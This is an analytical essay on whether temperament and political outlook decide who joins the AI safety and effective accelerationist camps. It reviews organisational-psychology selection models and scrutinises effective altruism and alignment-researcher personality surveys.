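# Do personality and worldview decide who joins the AI safety and accelerationist camps?

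## The two camps and the traits said to divide them

The AI safety community and the accelerationists, most of whom are in or near the technology industry, disagree about how fast to build advanced artificial intelligence. Members of the AI safety community work or organise to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, with little regulation. People within each camp largely agree about AI and often regard the other camp with contempt.

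Each camp also has a stereotype of the other that ignores its arguments. Accelerationists call their opponents "doomers" or "decels" (for decelerationists) and describe them as fearful. *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis essay sympathetic to accelerationism, reports that accelerationists find cautious technologists timid and docile, while outsiders often see accelerationists as reckless. Both stereotypes are claims about temperament, which psychologists can test by comparing how people inside and outside a group answer questionnaires on anxiety and risk-taking.

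The first question is whether temperament and prior political outlook affect who joins each camp. The second is how much agreement within a camp counts as evidence about AI if they do. If a thousand people weigh an argument separately and most accept it, an outsider has some reason to take it seriously. That reason is weaker if the thousand joined the camp because they were always going to find the argument persuasive.

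### The AI safety camp

Alignment researchers form the technical core of this camp. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even in the worst case. Other members work on policy or on bringing new people into the field. Only about 1,100 people worked in the field full time in 2025, a little over half of them on technical research.

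Many people in the AI safety camp came from two older movements. The rationalist community, whose members try to reason well and correct their own biases, grew up around Overcoming Bias, a blog that the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006, and later around the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to the risks of AI in 2005. Effective altruism (EA) began with charity, using evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists later came to see preventing an AI catastrophe as one of the most important goals. Since plenty of rationalists and effective altruists focus on other things, a survey of either community describes the safety camp only roughly.

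In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace the safety camp's beliefs to the expectation that, if AI keeps developing, it will eventually be possible to build autonomous agents that people are wholly unable to control. They add that alignment research mainly expresses utilitarian values, which extend to future generations, and that it seeks technical solutions to abstractly stated problems. They contrast it with AI ethics, which is concerned with present harms such as discrimination and whose researchers mostly think uncontrollable AI is negligibly likely for the foreseeable future. Some AI ethics researchers already make a version of the selection argument, objecting that alignment people come disproportionately from elite universities and are mostly affluent, secular white men, and that this narrowness shapes what the group thinks is important.

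The wider public first heard of the AI safety camp in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

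Caution is also a working rule in this field. Navaie compares alignment with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must show that certain failures will not happen and good average performance counts for little. On this view, even a 0.1% chance of failure could still mean a catastrophe, so researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false. An engineer who certifies aircraft follows similar rules and may be calm outside work. The camp's habit of dwelling on worst cases is therefore weak evidence on its own that its members are anxious.

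Members also learn from one another after they join. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four channels through which the camp's ideas develop and spread: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, presents the same research as a study of a community that combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and whose members have spread through industry, academia and policy organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths in doing so. These influences could produce agreement among people who shared no distinctive traits when they joined.

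### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), was named as a jab at EA. Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous Twitter user, announced it in May 2022 in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. He had met Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, in Twitter's live audio rooms. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), a transcript of one such conversation, Jezos recalls that the group started "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that". So the first members shared a dislike of the other camp before they had much of a doctrine.

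In late 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran an AI hardware start-up, Extropic. Verdon had explained the movement's appeal by saying that friends who worked on powerful technologies were getting depressed because everyone told them they were bad. Roose's *The Automation Race* quotes his remedy: "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

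In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in July 2022, the movement's founders start from thermodynamics. They argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that life, evolution and intelligence are all cases of this tendency. They describe firms and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the useful ones. By their account of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They reason that regulation slows adaptation by suppressing variance, and that regulators see only part of a chaotic system and rely on models too simple to steer it. They conclude that people should let markets discover what a new technology is for, and should help the process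 along.

The founders have no particular loyalty to biological life, and some call themselves post-humanists and expect intelligence to move to other materials to reach the stars. They dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, because they think evolution would favour the conscious ones. Their argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe favours to what people should do. A reader commenting on the *Notes* illustrates the problem with a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the patient's nutrients will be useful to the ecosystem.

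It is hard to say how many followers held these views. A LessWrong contributor argues in *What is up with e/acc* that most people in e/acc are apolitical and simply like new technology. By this account, they think a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, or at least unlikely enough that they expect AI to save far more lives than it takes, and they see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin. Another participant in the discussion doubts this and points to members who openly describe AI as humanity's successor. If the first description is right, much of the disagreement is about how likely a rogue AI is, and two people with the same appetite for risk could end up on opposite sides. The founders also deny opposing all safety work. Bayeslord called alignment valuable "reliability engineering" but objected to fear as a guide.

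Support from investors made the movement more influential. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put "e/acc" in his online profile and listed Jezos and Bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimist manifesto in October 2023. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, also signalled support.

By 2026 the accelerationist label had faded. A LessWrong post, *The slow death of the accelerationist*, argues that the movement is mostly dead because its enthusiasm became ordinary once everyone used AI, and no longer set anyone apart. This is one writer's opinion, published on the rival camp's home forum. The policy programme has outlived the label. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) finds the accelerationist ethos widespread in Silicon Valley and its venture capitalists influential in the White House. *Who is behind the AI safety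 backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile account, attributes much of that autumn's online campaign against AI safety to industry insiders and political groups.

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. The company Anthropic gave $40 million to a network on the safety side.

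Gage's guide sorts AI politics into six factions, and *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides. Many people with firm views on AI, including most of those in AI ethics, belong to neither camp, so readers can learn little about them from comparing the two.

### Why founders stand in for accelerationists

e/acc never had a membership roll, and many of its adherents hid behind pseudonyms. The nearest thing to a census that The New Atlantis mentions is an informal Twitter poll, in which accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. Technology founders are much easier to find, and researchers have questioned them in large numbers, about their politics as well as their personalities. They also resemble the people e/acc set out to celebrate, and several of its best-known supporters have started companies.

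The substitution is inaccurate in both directions, because some founders are on the safety side and many accelerationists have founded nothing. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple funds a political group allied with the safety network, and both Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, signed the 2023 pause letter. Among the accelerationists, Roose's early impression was of bored tech workers talking late into the night, and Yann LeCun, who has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger, made his name as a scientist.

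Some traits make people more likely to start companies whatever they think of AI, so a trait common among founders may have nothing to do with wanting AI sooner. Amodei and Verdon both took the risk of founding a company, despite their different views on AI. Founders and investors can also make fortunes if AI advances quickly, which could influence their opinions regardless of temperament.

### The traits and how researchers measure them

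Most personality research uses the Big Five, a model that describes people by their openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions, and it is the trait behind the "doomer" stereotype. Some questionnaires score it the other way round and call it emotional stability. In a typical item, respondents rate how accurately the phrase "get stressed out easily" describes them.

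Systemizing is the drive to analyse or build rule-based systems, such as engines, timetables or grammars. On the usual questionnaire, by the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I am fascinated by how machines work." The New Atlantis speculates along these lines that AI safety appeals to technologists who formalise social problems too much and take comfort in predicting behaviour with mathematics. But engineers in both camps might score high, in which case the trait would help explain why someone cares about the AI argument but not which side they take.

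Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful and abstract thought on any subject. A standard item is "I would prefer complex to simple problems." The trait sounds similar to systemizing, but someone who loves philosophy and has no interest in machinery would score high on need for cognition and low on systemizing.

Risk propensity is a person's self-reported general willingness to take risks. Large surveys often measure it with a single question that asks people to rate themselves from 0 (not at all willing) to 10 (very willing).

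A political predisposition is a lasting value or attitude, such as trust in markets, that a person holds before forming a view on a specific policy. One long-running international survey asks people to place themselves on a scale from "competition is good" to "competition is harmful". Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* illustrates how such an attitude might influence which camp a person joins, though one anecdote cannot establish how common this is. It was written by a self-described "radical libertarian at heart" who looked for reasons not to adopt the e/acc label, found none, and was comfortable with the movement's libertarian slant.

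All of these measures rely on self-report, so people may describe themselves as they would like to be. Members of a community that admires clear thinking or boldness have a reason to claim that trait.

### Two numbers: d and r

Researchers report the gap between two groups as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the group averages in units of the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread):

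d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If effective altruists averaged 55 on an anxiety scale and other people averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 10, d would be 0.5. If the scores also followed a bell curve, about 69% of effective altruists would be more anxious than the average other person. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

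The correlation, r, measures how closely two things go together across individuals. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If anxiety and worry about AI correlated at r = 0.2, people one standard deviation above average in anxiety would be, on average, 0.2 standard deviations above average in worry about AI. About 56% of people with above-average anxiety would also have above-average worry, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A correlation of that size can be real but nearly useless for guessing what a particular anxious person thinks about AI.

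## How a trait could filter who joins, and how to detect it

Members of a camp can become alike through several processes, only some of which involve self-selection. For example, anxious people may find the AI safety camp's arguments gripping and look for more (attraction). Employers and funders may favour anxious applicants, perhaps because they seem to take the danger seriously (choice by recruiters). Calm members may lose interest and leave (dropout). Or the work may make relaxed newcomers anxious (change after joining). A survey of current members could show the same average anxiety in all four cases.

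A fifth possibility is direct selection on belief, in which people join because they hear the arguments and find them sound. If temperament plays no part, members will agree about AI and have ordinary personalities.

### Schneider's model and what became of it

Organisational psychologists have argued about attraction, recruitment and dropout since the 1980s. Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, set out in an address published in 1987, holds that people are drawn to organisations that suit their personalities, that organisations hire people who fit, and that misfits leave, so each organisation grows more uniform. Schneider thought this dangerous because a uniform workforce would be slow to notice and respond to changes outside.

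Personality differs between organisations and between occupations. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that personality varied both between industries and between organisations in the same industry. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues) studied 6,582 people across eight organisations and eight occupations, and found that people in the same organisation resembled one another, as did people in the same occupation. A comparison of alignment researchers with the general public may therefore pick up the typical personality of a programmer.

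Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, also warn that what looks like sorting by personality may be sorting by age, sex or occupation. For example, older people report less appetite for risk, so a movement that recruits on campuses will look bolder than the adult population as a whole even if boldness doesn't affect who joins.

Two organisations can also have different average traits while each contains a wide mix of people, and a survey on a single date cannot show an organisation becoming more uniform. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) make both points in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, so they followed several samples over time. They found that hiring contributed most to making an organisation's members alike, while attraction contributed most to the differences between organisations. Organisations diverged most in neuroticism.

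Tests of single stages have given Schneider's theory less support. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, tested attraction alone in an experiment. They scored university students, most of them about to graduate, on fourteen psychological needs, including achievement, affiliation and order. The students then watched two simulated job interviews on video. One employer rewarded individual performance and the other rewarded effort for the collective good. Each student got an offer from both and had to accept one. The researchers left the job out of the interviews so that students would choose between organisations, not occupations.

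The students who chose one employer differed from those who chose the other in only one of fourteen needs, the need for achievement. With fourteen tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one will show a difference by luck. But the researchers had expected only two needs to matter, and achievement was one of them. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no support for the idea that dropout leaves the remaining people more alike.

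All these results concern employers, who interview applicants and pay people to stay. In contrast, anyone can read LessWrong, or join e/acc by adding the label to their profile. Recruiters have real power only where there is money to hand out, which means jobs, fellowships and grants on the safety side and venture capital among founders. Elsewhere, the sorting must depend mostly on who is attracted to a camp and who drops out.

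### Recruitment into AI safety

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, gives the fullest description of how people enter the safety camp. It opens with an imaginary but typical recruit, a computer science undergraduate who worries about the ethics of the technology and joins a student group to find like-minded people. The group reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines that outthink humans. The student follows the online forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted.

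Three processes could be at work in this story. Attraction determines who turns up to the first meeting, and recruiters choose who gets the job. The student also changes after joining, from having a general interest in ethics to holding a specific view of AI.

Ahmed gave more detail in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Recruits tended to come from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some from philosophy, and they read the same handful of books. Many wanted a place where they could discuss these ideas without stigma and have others take them seriously. Ahmed recalls people in effective altruism merchandise who said they did not really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. People who join for the community and adopt the beliefs later were not selected by whether the arguments persuaded them.

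This is good evidence that networks matter but poor evidence about temperament, because the team did not report how recruits' personalities compared with those of people who stayed away. They began with the FTX Future Fund, a large grant-maker that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, so they started from the part of the field that had won funding. Ahmed is also a critic of the community who thinks it draws on too few kinds of knowledge.

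*University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by someone who led a student group for a year before leaving the movement, makes a similar point. It reports that "every highly engaged EA I know has converged on AI safety". These people may have changed their views after joining. The pattern could equally come from dropout, if students who were unconvinced about AI left before becoming highly engaged. The author's own departure is one example of dropout.

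Getting a job in AI safety is hard. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience elsewhere, who called moving into the field the most complicated career move they had made. A long and uncertain entry process lets recruiters be selective. It may also put off people who dislike uncertainty, which would make the camp's paid staff calmer than its sympathisers.

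### From a gap to a joining rate

We can use a difference in average trait scores to estimate how the chance of joining depends on the trait. Suppose that chance is proportional to e^(bx), where x is a person's score in standard deviations from the population average and b is how strongly the trait matters. If b is zero, the trait makes no difference, and if b is positive, people with higher scores are more likely to join.

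If the trait follows a bell curve in the population, the share of people at each score is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Multiplying by the chance of joining gives the distribution among members:

e^(bx) × e^(−x²/2) = e^(b²/2) × e^(−(x − b)²/2)

The first factor on the right is a constant, and the second is a bell curve as wide as the original but centred on b. Members therefore average b standard deviations above the population, and the effect size d equals b.

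If b = 0.39, someone one standard deviation above average on the trait is e^0.39 / e^(−0.39) = e^0.78, or about 2.2, times as likely to join as someone one standard deviation below. This is the selection ratio. A d of 0.2 gives a ratio of about 1.5, and a d of 0.8 gives about 5. Even with a ratio of 2.2, about 35% of members are still below the population average on the trait. The formula cannot be exactly right, since no one's chance of joining can exceed 1, but this hardly matters for groups as small as these camps.

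The same algebra applies to several filters in a row, because the exponents add. Suppose the chance of hearing a camp's arguments is proportional to e^(0.20x), the chance of joining after hearing them to e^(0.10x), and the chance of staying to e^(0.09x). Members will again average 0.39 standard deviations above the public. But among people who have heard the arguments (the pool), a person one standard deviation above the public average is only about 1.2 times as likely to join as a person one below. Comparing members with the public would give a ratio of 2.2, which would greatly overstate how much the trait affects people's response to the arguments.

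Exposure is uneven. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* reports a survey of 938 New York University students, of whom only 7.4% could explain what effective altruism was. Students with high scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, were more likely to know, as were students of science, technology or the social sciences. But once everyone had read a short introduction, neither SAT scores nor gender predicted who agreed with it. Someone surveying existing effective altruists might find many high test scores and conclude that the ideas appeal to people who do well in tests, when such people had only been more likely to hear of them.

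*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Experts who have never encountered an argument have not rejected it, so a study should not count them as people whose temperament kept them from joining.

### Correlations inside a camp

When a survey covers only members and checks whether the anxious ones worry more about AI, selection can distort the answer in two ways.

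Range restriction can hide a trait's influence on who joins. A correlation depends on people differing, so it shrinks when a group contains only a narrow slice of the population. Suppose anxiety and worry about AI correlate at 0.5 among the public, and only people with above-average worry join the safety camp. Among members, the correlation falls to about 0.33. If only the most worried tenth join, it falls to about 0.23. A researcher who saw that lower figure might conclude that anxiety barely matters, even though it had a considerable influence on who joined.

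The other is collider bias, in which selection creates a correlation that the population lacks. Suppose that 4,000 people hear the arguments, that half are anxious and half enjoy abstract theory, and that the two traits are unrelated, so that there are 1,000 people in each combination. Either trait is a reason to join:

| | Number in the pool | Number who join |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious, enjoys theory | 1,000 | 300 |
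| Anxious, does not enjoy theory | 1,000 | 200 |
| Calm, enjoys theory | 1,000 | 200 |
| Calm, does not enjoy theory | 1,000 | 20 |

Among the 500 anxious members, 60% enjoy theory, compared with 91% of the 220 calm members. Anxiety and enjoyment of theory now correlate at about −0.3 because calm people with no taste for theory had little reason to join. Someone who surveyed only members might wrongly conclude that enjoying theory makes people calmer.

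Neither distortion is inevitable. Under the e^(bx) rule, members are as varied as the public, so there is no range restriction. Two traits that are unrelated in the public also stay unrelated among members if each multiplies the chance of joining by a fixed amount. The distortions arise when people join only above some cut-off, or when one good reason is nearly enough, as in the case above. Nobody knows which pattern fits either camp, so correlations among members are weak evidence of what drew them in.

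### Telling the processes apart

The cleanest way to rule out change after joining is to measure people before they join. In one study that Bretz and colleagues review, new university students described their backgrounds, then reported their jobs several years after graduating. The researchers sorted the jobs into six types and tried to predict each person's type from the early answers. Their predictions were correct for 24% of men and 20% of women, slightly better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing. Political scientists have similarly studied students to ask whether technology founders' politics predate their companies.

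Such studies need very large samples because the camps are so small. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.39, a researcher needs about 50 eventual joiners, even with unlimited non-joiners for comparison. If one student in a thousand eventually joins, the researcher would have to give the questionnaire to about 50,000 students and then wait to see who joins.

Following the same members over time can show whether a group's average changed because some people left or because those who stayed changed. Suppose new members average 52 on an anxiety scale, and those who remain after two years average 49. If those who remained already averaged 49 when they joined, the more anxious members tended to leave, but if they averaged 52, they became calmer. Researchers can distinguish the two only if the survey links each person's answers across years.

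Direct selection on belief is harder to isolate, because selecting people for a belief also selects for traits correlated with it. Suppose anxiety correlates with worry about AI at only 0.2 in the pool, and people enter the camp purely because of their worry. If members are two standard deviations more worried than average, they will also be about 0.4 standard deviations more anxious. Temperament has shaped the camp through belief if anxiety made the arguments more convincing, but if something else produced both the anxiety and the worry, the gap in anxiety is a by-product and temperament did not affect who joined.

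Belief in a danger cannot fully explain who joins, because plenty of people accept a danger without wanting to do anything about it. The New York University students also read a short introduction to existential risk that mentioned one philosopher's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century. About half then put the chance at 10% or more, but 47.9% of that group did not consider reducing the risk a global priority. Temperament is one of many possible reasons why some people who believe in the danger organise against it and others don't, along with moral views and competing plans.

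The remaining option is to compare joiners with people who encountered the ideas but didn't join. For AI safety, the closest thing to this comparison is a set of interviews that Vael Gates conducted in February and March 2022 with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented each of them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, by Shermohammed and Gates, reports that the interviewees were split on whether each argument was valid. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The share among all 97 would probably be lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected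 the arguments.

Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. None of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Agreeing, being interested and acting seem to be separate steps, and a trait could affect one but not the others.

In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2023) looked for factors that predicted which interviewed researchers were receptive to AI safety concerns. Researchers were rarely concerned unless they expected AI to match human abilities at some point. Those at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic (a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people, though Gates tested many relationships and did not correct for that). Those who had already heard of AI safety were also slightly more sympathetic, either because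 exposure persuades people or because sympathetic people seek out the topic. Almost nothing predicted who would change their beliefs permanently. Gates had data on age, field, employer and citations, but no personality scores, so we can't tell from the interviews whether anxious researchers were more likely to agree than calm ones.

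## Are effective altruists and alignment researchers unusually anxious?

Two surveys of these communities included personality tests, and their results conflict. In the 2018 EA Survey, male effective altruists (EAs) described themselves as calmer than other men of the same age. In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, found that both EAs and alignment researchers were more neurotic than the outside group it compared them with.

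The 2024 result fits the "doomer" stereotype, but the 2018 result contradicts it. The 2018 survey makes the better comparison, though it covers effective altruists in general and predates the recent AI boom.

### The 2018 EA Survey

The EA Survey is a large questionnaire for anyone involved in effective altruism. The 2018 edition had an optional section with personality questions, and 1,602 people answered at least some of them. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that now runs the survey, considered these answers a low priority and didn't publish them until 2024, after AE Studio and others had begun publishing their own data.

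The researchers used the Ten Item Personality Inventory, which has two items for each Big Five trait. For neuroticism, people rated from 1 to 7 how well "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" described them. The researchers reversed the second rating and averaged the two. The mean score for the 1,508 people who had one was 3.12, with a standard deviation of 1.53.

That average is hard to interpret without knowing how similar people outside EA score. Women usually score higher on neuroticism than men, scores tend to fall with age, and 67% of the survey's respondents were men, many of them young. Rethink Priorities therefore compared EAs with published norms for people of the same age and sex. Male EAs scored lower than other men their age, both at 21–30 (d = 0.39) and at 31–40 (d = 0.37, 95% CI 0.23 to 0.50). Rethink Priorities listed no difference for women, but only 29% of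 respondents were women, so a difference would have been harder to detect.

The figure for the younger men may be slightly too high. Rethink Priorities reported 0.388, with an interval from 0.255 to 0.421, but the middle of that interval is 0.338. The interval is about as wide as the one for conscientiousness in the same men, so the mismatch most likely comes from a single wrong digit in the 0.388. Correcting it would lower the selection ratio in favour of calm men only slightly, from about 2.2 to 2.0.

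Matching by age and sex does not account for other differences, such as education. People with more education tend to report slightly less neuroticism, and EA recruits heavily at universities, so some of the gap may reflect who goes to university.

### AE Studio's 2024 survey

AE Studio advertised its questionnaires on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers took part. Alignment researchers needed current grant funding to be eligible. The EA survey was for people who did no technical alignment work, and respondents had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

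Both groups scored significantly higher than the norm sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. The company suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion and an aversion to risk may partly motivate interest in these causes. In a separate write-up on the alignment researchers, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) call the result "somewhat unsurprising" because they think people drawn to alignment are especially concerned with avoiding bad long-term outcomes.

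This is plausible, but their anxiety could also come from the work itself or from something unrelated to AI, such as short-term contracts.

It is also unclear how representative the respondents were. The company's list of donations covers 164 EAs and 93 alignment researchers, so about three in ten respondents were presumably ineligible or chose no charity. About half of the EAs' donations went to animal charities. A researcher from Rethink Priorities pointed out in the comments that these EAs rated animal welfare and global health as more promising than AI risk, whereas the most engaged members in the much larger EA Survey gave AI risk a higher priority than either. The company replied that it had asked how promising each cause was, while the EA Survey had asked how many resources each should get. Even so, an EA sample that excludes alignment researchers and leans towards animal welfare is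 a poor guide to the AI safety camp.

One respondent heard about the alignment survey in the online chat of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money. They filled it in largely to earn the programme a $40 donation, and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 participants had said they were involved with the programme, and that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work. The respondent also looked through the data and saw little sign that personality scores depended on whether someone had published research, so loose enforcement of the entry rules probably doesn't explain the high neuroticism.

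### Why the results differ

The surveys differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | 2018 EA Survey | AE Studio: EAs | AE Studio: alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 1,500 | About 250 | About 125 |
| Intended for | Anyone involved in EA | People spending over five hours a week on a cause | People with current grant funding |
| Share of men | 67% | 60% | 84% |
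| Personality test | Ten Item Personality Inventory | Short Big Five Inventory | Short Big Five Inventory |
| Compared with | People of the same age and sex | Brazilian adults, unmatched | Brazilian adults, unmatched |
| Neuroticism | Lower among men | Higher | Higher |

The norm sample is the most obvious possible explanation. Rethink Priorities traced it to *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions* (Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues, 2023), a study that tested short forms of the Big Five Inventory in Brazil. The researchers recruited 3,565 Brazilian adults through social networks and university emails between September and November 2020, and published the averages as norms for Brazilians, not for people in general. The participants' average age was 33. The researchers reported that 71.5% were women, but their count of 2,788 women would make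 it 78%.

The samples were not matched by sex, but that should have made the EAs and alignment researchers look calmer. If women average 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism, a norm sample with 71.5% women would score about 0.29 above the male average, while a sample with 84% men would score only about 0.06 above it. Alignment researchers with ordinary temperaments would then look more than 0.2 standard deviations calmer than the norm sample. The date of the Brazilian study should have had a similar effect, since many people were anxious in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Age works in the other direction, because most of the alignment researchers were under 30, but the age difference is small.

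The norms that Mastrascusa and colleagues published are on a scale from 0 to 5, even though participants rated each item from 1 to 5 and nobody's average could be below 1. AE Studio says it "zero-indexed" the scores, which for a five-point item would normally mean a range from 0 to 4. The comparison depends on both groups' scores being on the same scale. Someone who chose the middle option every time would score 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The Brazilian average for neuroticism on the 20-item test was 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so depending on the scale, the same person could appear 0.8 standard deviations more anxious than the average Brazilian, 0.4 more anxious, or exactly average. A mismatch could have created a gap between the groups or hidden part of one, depending on how the company converted the scores.

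The other traits give some reason to suspect that the norms were too low. The EAs scored significantly higher than the Brazilians on all five traits, which is unusual because neurotic people tend to score slightly lower on the other four, as they did within the Brazilian sample (correlations ranged from −0.12 to −0.17). A group could really be high on all five, but faulty norms would produce the same pattern. The extraversion result looks especially doubtful. One reader who had been to many of these communities' events was surprised to see them described as extraverted, and EAs in the 2018 survey averaged 3.74 out of 7 on that trait, slightly below the middle of the scale.

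Changing the questionnaire can also shift the results. The Brazilians averaged 2.0 for neuroticism on the 20-item test, which has four items per trait, but the same people averaged 2.4 on the 10-item test, which has two. The difference is about 0.3 standard deviations. The two surveys of EAs also had different results for agreeableness, and researchers from both agreed on the reason. The 2018 test included the item "critical, quarrelsome", and many EAs said it described them, though they also tended to call themselves sympathetic and warm. The 2024 test had no such item. One of the 2024 researchers wondered whether EAs had taken "critical" to mean good at critical thinking, in which case the item might partly measure openness. Rethink Priorities checked and found virtually no correlation between that item and the openness items.

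The stricter entry rules do not seem to explain the difference in neuroticism. The roughly 250 people in Rethink Priorities' survey who said they volunteered more than five hours a week were, if anything, a little calmer than the other respondents. Rethink Priorities considers EA Forum membership a better sign of commitment, and members differed little from everyone else. People who exaggerate how much they volunteer may also exaggerate how calm they are, so neither check is perfect.

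The remaining possibility is that EAs became more anxious between 2018 and 2024, when FTX and its grant-making fund collapsed and ChatGPT made rapid AI progress hard to ignore. Rethink Priorities doubts that personalities changed much, because the community's mix of ages and sexes barely changed. This evidence is indirect, but adult personality is fairly stable, so a large change in the average would probably require many people to join or leave.

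These checks make the 2024 result hard to interpret, though the 2018 result has no comparable flaw. The 2024 respondents may well have been more anxious than similar people elsewhere, but a comparison with Brazilian norms on an uncertain scale is weak evidence of this.

### Mental health and the strain of the work

Mental health surveys measure something slightly different from personality tests, because a person with a calm temperament can still suffer from a stressful job. But the surveys help show whether working in these communities makes people anxious.

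The most alarming numbers come from surveys about mental health. In a 2018 survey, 45% of 303 EAs said a professional had diagnosed them with at least one mental disorder. The analyst compared this with national estimates, none of which exceeded about 25% in the countries where EA has a presence. But people who have struggled with their mental health are more likely to answer a survey about it, and a count of everyone who has ever had a diagnosis will be higher than a count of those who are ill now. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, based on 352 responses, lists depression and anxiety as the most common problems, but the survey was meant to learn about the experiences of members who struggle, so it cannot be used to estimate how many do. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* describes a third survey, which built on the first two and was not designed to be representative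 either.

The best evidence on whether EA harms people's mental health comes from the 2022 EA Survey, in which 36.8% of respondents said their experiences with EA had improved their mental health, 36.0% said it had stayed about the same, and 16.4% said it had worsened. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, conclude that EA is probably neutral or good for most people who engage with it. They also report no significant difference between respondents focused on long-term causes, which include AI risk, and those focused on nearer-term ones.

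Wise and colleagues published this through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, but they acknowledge that people who left after bad experiences are under-represented. They also know of no comparison between rates of mental health problems among EAs and among outsiders of similar age, sex, nationality and education. They add that things may have changed since the survey, perhaps because of growing concern about existential risk.

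In July 2026, the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg discussed a small, more recent survey on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on high-impact careers. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, AI, animal welfare or building the EA community, and most were between 25 and 45. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression, but 54% reported anxiety or worry around their work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 68% had trouble switching off. The typical respondent chose six difficulties from a list. The strain had led 45% to at least consider cutting back or leaving.

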